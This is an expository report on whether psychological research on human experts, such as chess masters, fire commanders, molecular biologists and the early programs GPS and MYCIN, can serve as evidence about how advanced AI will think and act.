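# What human expert thinking can tell us about advanced AI

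## What is the claim, and when would human experts count as evidence about AI?

Expert cognition is how people at the top of a field perceive, reason, decide and learn in it. Psychologists have long studied it for its own sake, and some writers now propose using their research to predict the behaviour of advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts across many fields. The best scientists and thinkers are the most capable minds anyone has been able to observe at length, so their habits might be evidence of how any very capable mind works. Whether those habits are good evidence depends largely on why experts think the way they do.

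The plainest statement of the idea comes from Chapman (2023), in *Better without AI*, a book mostly about AI disasters less extreme than human extinction. Chapman has a PhD in artificial intelligence from MIT and is a severe critic of the technology behind current systems. He makes the proposal in two chapters, "What is the role of intelligence in science?" and "What do unusually intelligent people do?". According to the notes to Fluidity's *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?* (2024), an episode of the authorised audiobook, "it could help to investigate what the most intelligent humans do" when trying to foresee the actions and methods of a superintelligent AI. Similarly, anyone who wants to speed up science and technology dramatically could look at what the best scientists and technologists do. Chapman recommends this as a place to look and does not promise that the answer is there.

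Chapman's reason is that discussions of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world drastically) seem to him to depend on particular models of "science" and "intelligence" that participants leave implicit. He worries that these models may be wrong, in which case the conclusions would fail too, but he does not ask for exact definitions. For example, the argument that a much more intelligent AI would make science go much faster assumes that a shortage of intelligence is what holds science back now. If slow experiments or scarce instruments hold it back, the conclusion can fail even if everything the argument assumed about AI is true. Chapman doubts that intelligence has done as much for human power as people suppose.

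An earlier summary by Chapman (2023) concludes that steering towards a good future may depend more on finding out what causes technological progress than on reasoning about AI. *The Role Of Intelligence In Science* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024) also points readers towards the study of progress, listing Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen's 2019 call for a "new science of progress" beside the two chapters. A later group of chapters covers what exceptional scientists do differently from mediocre ones, and whether training could close the gap. According to the notes for Fluidity's *Scientific Progress Without AI* (2024), however, breakthroughs depend on unusual social circles and their practices. If that is right, a study of individual minds would miss part of what makes a great scientist effective.

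Sotala used human experts for this purpose some years before Chapman. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, he wanted to know how much more capable than people AI could become, and how easily. He wrote that he would ideally have used a precise theory from AI research of how a system acquires its abilities, but there was no such theory, so he used the literature on human expertise instead. That is a respectable reason to use it, but the reason weakens as AI systems become available to study directly, and any prediction from human experts now has to be checked against what those systems do.

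### Some terms from AI

A language model is an AI that developers train first to predict human-written text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. In the first stage, developers repeatedly feed it text and adjust it to improve its guesses about what comes next. The amount of text is far outside human experience. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the example of GPT-3, which learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to produce that many words.

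Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In the standard set-up, as Sotala describes it, an agent interacts with its environment in steps, each time choosing an action and then receiving an observation and a reward. For a language model, the action is a stretch of text and the reward is a score, which may come from a person's rating or from an automatic check that a sum is correct. The score shapes what the model does, but it does not follow that the model comes to want the score or anything else.

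Many language models produce written-out reasoning, a sometimes long passage of intermediate steps before the final answer. It looks like a person working on paper, and researchers can compare it with what experts write or say while they work. An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. It works through a task in many steps and can use the result of each step in the next.

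Superintelligence is the loosest of these terms. Sotala uses the definition of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls it any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds. Speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do, collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system, and quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Human experts are presumably a better guide to the first two than to the third, because a physicist running a thousand times faster, or ten thousand physicists in close contact, would still be doing recognisable physics. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* sets the bar higher than Bostrom does, using the word for a mind of arbitrarily high ability limited only by physical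 law. Advanced AI, as this report uses the term, begins much lower, at the level of the best human experts, where comparison with people is most informative.

### Four different predictions

Chapman's question, "what a superintelligent AI might do, and how", includes several smaller questions, and evidence that helps answer one can be useless for answering another.

The narrowest prediction is about whether an AI will use methods similar to those of human experts. Expert mathematicians, for example, try special cases, look for an analogy with a problem they have already solved, and drop unpromising approaches early. This prediction is the closest to what research on expertise measures, and the easiest to check.

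Expert performance also gives a lower bound on the level of ability that is possible, because anything a person has done can be done. It doesn't show how much headroom there is, meaning how much better than the best humans it is possible to be at a task. AI Impacts finds it "a bit suspicious" to assume that human intelligence is close to the maximum. An AI's abilities also need not come in the same combination as a person's. A person who can do research mathematics can nearly always also follow a recipe and notice a joke. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that AI is likely to defy such familiar patterns and to be superhuman in some domains while falling below people in others. If so, learning that an AI is "as good as the best mathematician" would tell us little about its abilities outside mathematics.

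Goal-directedness is choosing actions because they are expected to bring about some outcome. A very intelligent system need not be goal-directed, though definitions of intelligence can suggest otherwise. Sotala uses a well-known definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and he assumes that human expertise consists in predicting which actions best further one's goals. But a system can have an ability without intending to use it, just as a locksmith can open most of the front doors in town without intending to do so. Chapman also warns against treating human-like agency as the only dangerous kind, because an AI could do the harm an agent does in quite inhuman ways. This counts to some extent against his own proposal. A study of scientists could show at most whether AI will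 have goals in the way that scientists do.

The last question is which outcomes an AI would pursue, if it pursued any. Scientists work out of curiosity, rivalry, the wish for recognition, concern for the sick, and the need to earn a living. Chapman complains that speculation about autonomous AI assumes simplistic theories of motivation, and studying real scientists would at least complicate those theories. But it might not supply the right theory for a machine, because an AI could go through a proof in the same steps as a great mathematician without sharing any of the mathematician's reasons for working on it.

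### When a human trait carries over

Suppose researchers establish that the best people in a field have a particular trait. Whether this is evidence about AI depends on where the trait came from.

A trait of expert thinking may be task-driven, meaning that experts have it because the problem demands it, so any good solver would too. Or an AI may inherit the trait from training on what people wrote or approved. In both cases the human finding is evidence about AI. If the trait is human-specific, a product of human biology, evolution or social life, the finding is little or no evidence about AI.

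Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, makes the best argument for sorting traits this way. He explains much of human thinking by three limitations. People have limited time, because a life contains well under a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. And they have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. On this account, an AI should share a human trait when it faces the constraint that produced the trait.

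Griffiths's example of subgoals shows how easily a result of human limits can be mistaken for part of intelligence itself. People habitually break large problems into smaller ones. Griffiths argues that they do this because their computation is limited, and that a system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the final goal. For the Rubik's cube, researchers have found the shortest solution from every position. It never takes more than 20 moves, but these solutions have little structure and are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, with methods that go through subgoals, such as finishing one side first, and fit in a short booklet. Griffiths sees the same difference in Go, where experts found the play of new AI systems alien because they could not tell what particular moves were for.

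So whether a trait is task-driven depends on both the task and the solver's limits. The cube can be solved without subgoals, but a solver with a human memory more or less needs them. Much of what scientists do may likewise be a way of coping with a small brain and a short life, and a machine could skip it. But machines have limits too. No one can build a lookup table for biology, and any physical machine will run short of computation on a hard enough problem. Data can also be scarce. Griffiths names particle physics and cosmology as sciences with little data, and expects machine learning to look more like human learning in such settings.

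Inheritance is different because the problem doesn't have to require the trait. A language model may set out a proof in a certain order because mathematicians do, even when another order would work as well. It can inherit fashions and mistakes in the same way. But it can't directly inherit anything that never reached the training material. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how language models gather data with how scientists build knowledge, using a 2014 study in which scientists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. Such choices are a large part of scientific judgement. To the extent that they depend on conversation and reputation that nobody wrote down, a model trained on text can inherit little of that judgement.

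Some human-specific traits, like fatigue, are obvious, but others are easy to mistake for features of good thinking in general. Griffiths regards teaching, and to a degree language, as responses to limited communication; machines that can copy data directly to one another might need neither. Scientific conduct is a harder case. Scientists mostly report their results honestly, partly because colleagues, journals and employers are watching. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems while failing in unintuitive ways and remaining unconstrained by social norms and institutional structures. To the extent that good conduct depends on those structures, human scientists' conduct is poor evidence about an AI that works outside them.

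A trait can have more than one origin. For example, checking a small case before attempting a general proof is probably useful to any solver with limited resources, and it is also common in textbooks. An AI could acquire the habit in either way, which makes it safer to predict that it will.

### A worked example

Usually nobody knows for certain where a trait came from, so we have to assign probabilities to its possible origins. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

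Say that top mathematicians share some habit, and that it is 60% likely to be task-driven. If it is, there is a 90% chance that an advanced AI shares it. Otherwise the habit is human-specific, and the chance is 20%, which is not zero because an AI might arrive at the same habit for reasons of its own. The chance that the AI has the habit is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62.

If *p* is the first number, the probability that the habit is task-driven, and the other two numbers stay fixed, the answer is 0.2 + 0.7*p*. A *p* of 0.3 gives 0.41, and a *p* of 0.9 gives 0.83. Every ten percentage points of disagreement about the origin of the habit leads to seven points of disagreement about the AI. Two people can therefore accept the same research on mathematicians and still make opposite predictions about the AI.

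The example leaves out inheritance, in which AI picks up a habit from human text even though the task does not demand it. We can include it by splitting the remaining 40% equally between two cases. There is a 20% chance that the habit is of this kind, in which case an AI has it with 70% probability. There is also a 20% chance that it is human-specific, in which case an AI has it with 20% probability, as before. The total becomes 0.54 + 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.72. The middle term would be smaller for a system that learned without human text, so the same fact about mathematicians can support different predictions about different AIs.

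How informative 0.62 is also depends on what one would have guessed without looking at mathematicians. The research has added a good deal if that guess was 0.3, but almost nothing if it was already about 0.6.

The most important number, *p*, is also the hardest to estimate. Observing the same experts more will not settle it, because a task-driven habit and a human-specific one can look identical in people. It helps to find a good solver that is not human, or that works under different limits, and check whether it has the same habit. For example, the lookup table solves the cube without subgoals, so anyone who was sure that subgoals were necessary ought to lower their *p*.

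There are two objections to the whole approach. The first is that human minds are too limited to be a guide, because the best living scientist may be far from the best possible one. *Above-Average AI Scientists* points out that someone was the best physicist in Ancient Greece, and it is doubtful that this person could have imagined Newton. The second is that human motives are peculiar to humans because they come from an evolutionary and social history that no AI has been through, so even a complete account of what drives great scientists might tell us nothing about a machine's motives.

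## What is known about how experts and scientists think?

Psychologists know much more about how people play chess than about how they do physics. Chess players have ratings based on their wins and losses, so researchers can tell who is better and by how much. They can also give a world champion and a beginner the same position. Nothing similar exists for scientists. The best-supported findings about expert cognition therefore come from chess and a few other activities with clear results. There is less evidence about scientific discovery, which is what Chapman's proposal is mostly about.

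### What chess masters see

Adriaan de Groot was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international chess player when he began the research that founded the field. Between 1938 and 1943 he showed players an unfamiliar position from a real tournament game and asked them to choose a move as if the game were their own, saying everything they were thinking. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. Masters chose better moves than weaker players but did not calculate further ahead. De Groot (1978) recalls in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, first published in Dutch in 1946, that he had expected them to do both.

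A separate experiment gave a clue to what they were doing instead. Only four players took part, and each looked at a position for a few seconds and then tried to reconstruct it from memory. According to *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009), the grandmaster was Euwe and the master was de Groot himself. Over 14 positions, these two each scored 93%, while an expert just below master level scored 68% and an average club player 51%.

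In one trial, the master remembered what the pieces could do better than where they stood. The experimenter had mistakenly put a black pawn where a bishop belonged. After viewing the position for seven seconds, the master was puzzled, because he felt sure that Black could not be a piece down. He tried to deduce where the missing bishop was. He ruled out certain squares because a bishop there would have attacked a pawn that he remembered as attacked only once. He thought it was probably not on its home square either, because he remembered that Black was ready to castle.

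In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player saw a board for five seconds. With middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces from real games, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master had a better memory only for the kind of position that comes up in chess.

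To find out what the master was remembering, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between placing one piece and the next. Players put down a few pieces quickly, paused, and put down a few more. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other usually defended one another, stood side by side, or were of the same colour and type. Chase and Simon called such a group a chunk. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were of three familiar kinds: pawn chains, the arrangement around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

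Chase and Simon's explanation was that everyone's short-term memory holds only a handful of items, or chunks, but a master's chunks are bigger. The measurements only partly fit this. In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4, as the explanation predicts. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 to the beginner's 5.3, when they had expected the same number. They suggested that he might be organising chunks into larger structures, or filling gaps with good guesses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) cite an estimate that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

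Textbooks made the random-board result famous but simplified it. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random positions better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 study, which had only one player at each level. But the advantage is small. A player rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a good club player and a master, recalls about five more pieces from a real board and about one more from a random board.

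*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers fields other than chess, including music and computer programming. Experts remembered scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that probably went unpublished. Presumably a scrambled chess board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, which the expert notices. This supports the idea that experts store a great many small patterns, because a random board has no overall plan to grasp.

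Psychologists who study expertise use the term mental representation for a stored structure that an expert uses to judge what matters in a situation, what to expect and what to do. A chunk is a simple example. The way chess experts think reflects both the limits of human memory and the difficulty of chess itself. Players need to compress a board into a few chunks because human short-term memory is small, and a machine that can hold the whole board has no such need. But any solver that can't examine every line of play would benefit from recognising which features of a position matter.

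De Groot's result about calculation has held up less well than his result about memory. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players at four levels of skill and had them think aloud. Masters looked an average of 5.0 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side), and the weakest group looked 2.9 plies ahead. But masters and good club players examined about the same number of positions in total, 58 and 57. Masters considered fewer possible first moves, 3.2 on average compared with 6.5 for the club players. The relation between skill and calculation may even reverse among the strongest players. Gobet cites an earlier study in which masters examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23.

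So strong players calculate somewhat deeper than weaker ones, and they consider fewer and better moves. Other approaches also work, since chess programs have beaten the best humans while examining vastly more positions than any person could.

### Deciding without comparing options

Chess players often have several minutes for a move, but commanders of fire crews may have no time to weigh up alternatives. Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders make good decisions in those conditions. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the commanders usually thought of only one option, and it was usually enough. The researchers had guessed that a commander would narrow the choice down to two options and compare them.

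Klein called this recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, such as a garage fire. According to Sotala, he then knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next, and how people normally respond. He imagines carrying out the normal response, and if it works in his imagination, he does it. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan, or moves on to the next most plausible one if he can't easily fix it. He stops at the first plan that seems good enough.

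Expectations also help the commander notice mistakes. If the fire doesn't behave as a garage fire should, the commander has probably misjudged it and needs to work out what is going on. Unfamiliar situations require more simulation. In Sotala's example, a firefighter has to lift someone out of a difficult spot. He pictures attaching a rescue harness at various points on the person's body and considers whether each would put dangerous force on them. The simulation is only as good as his knowledge of harnesses and bodies, so imagination here depends on stored patterns as much as recognition does.

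Researchers have since found the same process in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations. But they learned about it mostly from interviews, and identified experts mostly by asking colleagues who was good. The studies are therefore better evidence of how experienced people decide than of whether comparing options would make their decisions worse. Whether to compare options also depends on how much time there is. Taking the first workable plan is sensible when a roof may fall in, but a scientist with a year to design an experiment has time to compare several designs. A machine that thinks much faster than a person might have time to compare options even in a house fire.

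### Practice and feedback

According to the best-known explanation, from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, experts build their stock of patterns through deliberate practice. He meant exercises that target a particular weakness, are slightly too hard for the learner, and come with feedback. In 1993 Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer compared violinists at a music academy in Berlin. The best students estimated that they had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18, good students about 5,300, and students training to be music teachers about 3,400.

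Feedback is essential to practice, because someone who repeats a drill without finding out how well it went may ingrain their mistakes. Sotala, following Ericsson, describes learning as a loop in which a novice tries something, sees what happens, and forms a rough mental representation that predicts what will happen next time.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, combined the results of 88 studies to estimate how much of the variation in performance between people goes along with differences in how much they had practised. The share was 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. It was also larger in more predictable activities.

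Even in games, then, about three quarters of the variation is associated with other factors, such as talent, starting age or measurement error. The estimate for professions is harder to interpret, because the people in such studies have all trained already and job performance is hard to measure. It does not mean that surgeons could skip their training. Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis counted many activities that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice. However, the correlations may also exaggerate the effect of practice, since people with a gift for the violin probably enjoy practising more and find better teachers.

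The role of general intelligence is also unsettled. In 1996 Gobet and Simon wrote that the few available studies had found no advantage for chess players outside chess. But *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis that Gobet co-wrote, found that chess players outperform non-players in cognitive skills related to intelligence. This could mean that chess makes people cleverer, or that clever people are more likely to take up chess and stick with it.

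### Why some professions have no real experts

Experience does not always produce skill. In 1992, James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many occupations and sorted them by how well experienced people perform in them. The lists below follow Sotala.

| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
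| Poor | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, astrologers, student admissions staff, court judges, behavioural researchers, counsellors, personnel selectors, parole officers, lie detector judges, intelligence analysts, stockbrokers |

The people on the poor list are no less intelligent or educated. Shanteau put the difference down largely to the tasks. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day from the same kinds of data, and knows by the next day whether it was right. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn the answer. Shanteau also thought that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same, as soil and grain do.

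Klein had spent much of his career admiring expert intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his documenting its errors. They expected to disagree, but over several years of joint work they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues that predict what will happen, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

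Buildings probably give some sign before they collapse, and a commander who has attended many fires can learn to notice it. Share prices are different, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted tomorrow's price, and today's price would reflect it. Long-term political forecasters also lack reliable signs to learn from. Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasts for fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers, though he later found some amateurs who were much better than average at forecasting over shorter periods. People can still learn from outcomes that are regular but uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but good bets pay off reliably enough for people to learn to make them.

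Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment is reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt confident in them. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, simple formulas predicted better than professionals in 63, about equally well in 65, and worse in eight. Kahneman and Klein explain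 that most of these tasks offered only weak cues, and that a formula has the advantage of weighing such cues the same way each time.

They add that skill is usually uneven within a profession. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters are better at temperature than at hail. Skill in science is probably uneven too. Physicists and mathematicians are on Shanteau's good list and behavioural researchers are on his poor one, but even a mathematician gets much better feedback on some decisions than on others. A mathematician may learn of a flaw in a proof within an afternoon, but may never learn whether it was wise to spend ten years on one approach, because nobody sees what the other approaches would have yielded. We should therefore trust a great scientist's judgement about a calculation more than their judgement about where the field is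 going, and expect to learn more about how a capable solver works by studying the first.

Both conditions concern the problem and the information available, so they should apply to any learner. A machine might need fewer examples than a person, or be able to use far more, but it can't learn to predict an outcome if none of the available evidence helps predict it.

### Scientists at work

Research usually means doing something nobody has done before, which is hard to explain fully with a theory of expertise as recognition. To see how scientists cope, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories. He recorded their meetings, interviewed the researchers and read their drafts, and described the results in *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995) and later papers.

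More than half of the experimental results surprised the people who obtained them. They usually blamed the method first, suspecting, for example, a contaminated sample or a wrong temperature. That is reasonable, because most odd laboratory results come from mistakes. They started looking for a new explanation only when the surprising result persisted through further experiments, and from then on they paid it close attention.

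Dunbar's scientists also used between three and fifteen analogies in a typical meeting. When solving a problem, they compared their gene with a similar gene, or their organism with a related one. They rarely used the distant analogies found in popular histories of science, such as Kekulé seeing the structure of benzene in a dream of a snake biting its tail. They used more distant comparisons mainly to explain an idea to somebody else. Their problem solving was much closer to a chess master's use of familiar positions than to sudden inspiration.

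Much of the reasoning took place between people. Researchers tended to explain away inconvenient results, and colleagues in meetings would reject their explanations and propose others. Dunbar saw two laboratories run into the same problem, a protein that kept sticking to a filter. The members of one laboratory all had similar backgrounds in the bacterium *E. coli*, and they spent weeks trying fixes one at a time. In the other, people from several specialities proposed analogies from their own experience and solved the problem in one meeting. This is a single incident, but it supports Chapman's suspicion that some of what makes a scientist effective comes from the group.

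Dunbar had earlier studied discovery under more controlled conditions. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), David Klahr and Dunbar gave 20 undergraduates a programmable toy vehicle. The students learned all its controls except a key marked RPT, and had to find out by experiment what that key did. RPT 4, for example, made the vehicle repeat the last four instructions once, but most students assumed that the number set how many times the program, or its last step, would repeat.

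Klahr and Dunbar describe discovery as a simultaneous search through possible hypotheses and possible experiments. A hypothesis suggests which experiment to run, and the result rules hypotheses out or brings new ones to mind. When their first idea failed, some of the students they studied, whom they called theorists, thought back over what they knew until they came up with a different kind of hypothesis. Others, the experimenters, kept running experiments with no definite hypothesis until they noticed a pattern. Nearly all the students eventually found the correct hypothesis, but the experimenters needed about twice as many experiments as the theorists.

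Experimenting with a toy for an hour is very different from a career in biology, because the toy has a definite answer, tests are easy to run, and nobody's reputation is at stake. Still, the general scheme is a good candidate for a task-driven trait, because anything that learns by experiment has to choose which hypotheses to consider and which experiments to run. The scheme is vague enough to fit a great physicist, a child, and a machine that tries hypotheses at random, so finding that an AI searches through both hypotheses and experiments would not show that it searches well.

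The classic account of mathematical problem solving is *How to Solve It* (1945), by the mathematician George Polya. He divided the work into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back at the result. His main subject was heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a solution. They include solving a simpler version first, looking for a solved problem with the same unknown, working backwards from what you want to prove, and dropping one of the conditions to see what happens. He also suggested asking, after finishing, whether you could have obtained the result in another way.

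Polya based this on his own experience and teaching rather than on experiments, and the advice turned out to be hard to use. Alan Schoenfeld, who taught problem solving to university students and studied how they worked, argued in *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985) that a heuristic such as "try special cases" is a label for many different techniques. For a problem involving a whole number *n*, one tries 1, 2, 3 and 4 and looks for a pattern, while for a problem about polynomials the useful cases may be ones that factor easily. A student who has been told only to "try special cases" lacks a mathematician's knowledge of which ones to try.

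Schoenfeld also noticed that students often chose an approach within a minute and pursued it until time ran out. A mathematician working on an unfamiliar problem kept asking whether the current approach was working, and dropped several approaches. A finished proof doesn't show this habit, though it may be as important as anything on Polya's list.

### Can experts report how they think?

Polya described his own thinking, Klein's commanders described theirs, and de Groot's players thought aloud. How much we can trust these accounts depends on how accurately people can report their own thinking.

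In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own judgements and make up plausible ones without realising it. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% picked the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

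Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to scientific insight. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord so that it moved. Many then found the answer within a minute, but most did not mention the hint when he asked how they had thought of it. One subject, a professor of psychology, instead reported a sudden image of monkeys swinging through trees. Some famous scientists' accounts of their moments of discovery may well also miss what prompted the idea.

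Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that such failures are to be expected when researchers ask people to explain the causes of their behaviour after the fact. They argued that people who instead say whatever is passing through their minds while they work only have to voice thoughts they are already attending to, without theorising about them. Later evidence supports an important part of this defence. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people performed, whereas asking them to explain themselves tended to improve performance and so changed the thinking under study.

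The two positions are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Think-aloud records are good evidence of which moves a player considered and in what order, but poor evidence of why those moves came to mind, because recognition is too fast and automatic for players to report much about it. Simon himself accepted this: in their 1973 paper, Chase and Simon judged that chess players probably could not introspect on how they perceived the board, so they measured the pauses between placing pieces instead of simply asking the master what he saw.

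Careful questioning can recover some of the knowledge that experts can't explain unprompted. Kahneman and Klein describe intensive care nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not say how they knew. Interviewers went through particular cases with them in detail and compiled a list of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. The method worked because the interviewers asked what the nurses had noticed about particular babies rather than relying on the nurses' theories about their own skill.

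Published papers are an even worse record of how scientists think, because they are written to persuade readers. The biologist Peter Medawar complained in 1964 that the scientific paper misrepresents scientific thinking. It presents the observations first and the conclusion last, as if the scientist had gathered facts with an open mind, when usually the scientist had used a hypothesis to choose which observations to make. Dunbar found that researchers soon forgot many of the analogies that had helped them in meetings. The published papers left out those analogies too, so without his recordings they would have been lost.

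### Why famous successes mislead

We can read about Newton, Darwin and Einstein to find traits that the best thinkers shared, but we don't know how many forgotten scientists had the same traits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten out of 1,000 scientists become famous, and that nine of the ten were stubborn, holding on to an idea for years against the evidence. A biographer who studied only those ten could not conclude that stubbornness helps, because that depends on how many of the other 990 were stubborn too. If 500 of the 1,000 scientists were stubborn, then 1.8% of the stubborn ones became famous and only 0.2% of the rest, so stubborn scientists were nine times as likely to succeed. If 900 were stubborn, the rate was 1% in both groups and stubbornness made no difference. If 990 were stubborn, fewer than 1% of them became famous, compared with one of the ten who were not, so stubborn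 scientists were less likely to succeed.

Luck makes the problem worse. A risky habit, such as betting a career on one unlikely idea, can ruin most of the people who adopt it and still be common among the most famous, because cautious people rarely have such large successes. Kahneman and Klein similarly criticise business books that celebrate leaders who followed their gut feelings, since many of those successes owe more to luck than to genius. People also tend to call a scientist persistent if the idea turns out to be right and obstinate if it turns out to be wrong, and they may never write about the failures.

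To learn what makes experts better, researchers also need to study people who did less well at the same task, as the chess researchers did. De Groot found that grandmasters looked several moves ahead, but weaker players did too, so most of the grandmasters' advantage had to come from something else. If he had tested only grandmasters, readers would have thought that looking ahead explained their strength.

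Research on scientists seldom compares successful scientists with unsuccessful ones. In the 1950s the psychologist Anne Roe interviewed 64 eminent American scientists and was struck by how completely their work absorbed them, but she had no matching group of obscure scientists, who may have been just as absorbed. Dunbar chose his laboratories partly because they were good. He observed that successful biologists use analogies to closely related research and argue over surprising results, but unsuccessful biologists may do both just as often.

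## What happened when earlier AI was compared with human experts?

Researchers have compared computer programs with human experts since the 1950s, so the idea of predicting AI from people can be checked against past results. At first, programmers studied how people solve problems and wrote those methods into their programs. Some later programs learned what to look for without being given those methods. They are a much better test of the idea, because nobody had programmed them to think like experts.

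### Programs modelled on people

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who also worked on the chess memory experiments, wanted a program that would solve problems and also serve as a theory of how people solve them. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they began work on the General Problem Solver in 1957. Its main method, means-ends analysis, was to compare the present situation with the goal, pick out a difference, and look for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Their everyday example was a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and driving reduces it. But the car won't start without a new battery, so the next goal is to get one.

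Newell and Simon had students think aloud while solving logic problems, then compared the transcripts with their program's steps and found that many matched. But they had used transcripts like these to design the program, so the match shows only that means-ends analysis can produce human-like behaviour. A good solver designed in some other way might behave quite differently. They were also too optimistic about chess. In the late 1950s Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within a decade (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*), but it took nearly forty years.

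The medical program MYCIN, which a Stanford group developed in the 1970s, relied on a large store of specialist knowledge instead of a general method. It recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Its knowledge was stored as if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. One rule gave evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism was *Bacteroides* if the patient had a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut. If another rule supported the same organism with strength 0.4, MYCIN added 0.4 of the remaining 0.3, giving 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

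The programmers got these rules by going through real cases with specialists. When a specialist disagreed with the program's advice, they traced the rules behind that advice until they found one that was wrong or missing. They also added information from published case reports and hospital records.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared MYCIN with doctors in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatments based on the same summaries that went into MYCIN. Eight outside experts then rated all the prescriptions, including the patients' actual treatments, without knowing that a computer had produced any of them. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time. The five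 faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%.

MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on just ten cases, so it is safer to say that it matched good specialists on one disease. Yu and colleagues attributed its success partly to thoroughness. MYCIN kept every rule it was given, including those for rare diseases, and checked every case for small clues, such as a week of headaches before admission, which suggested tuberculosis.

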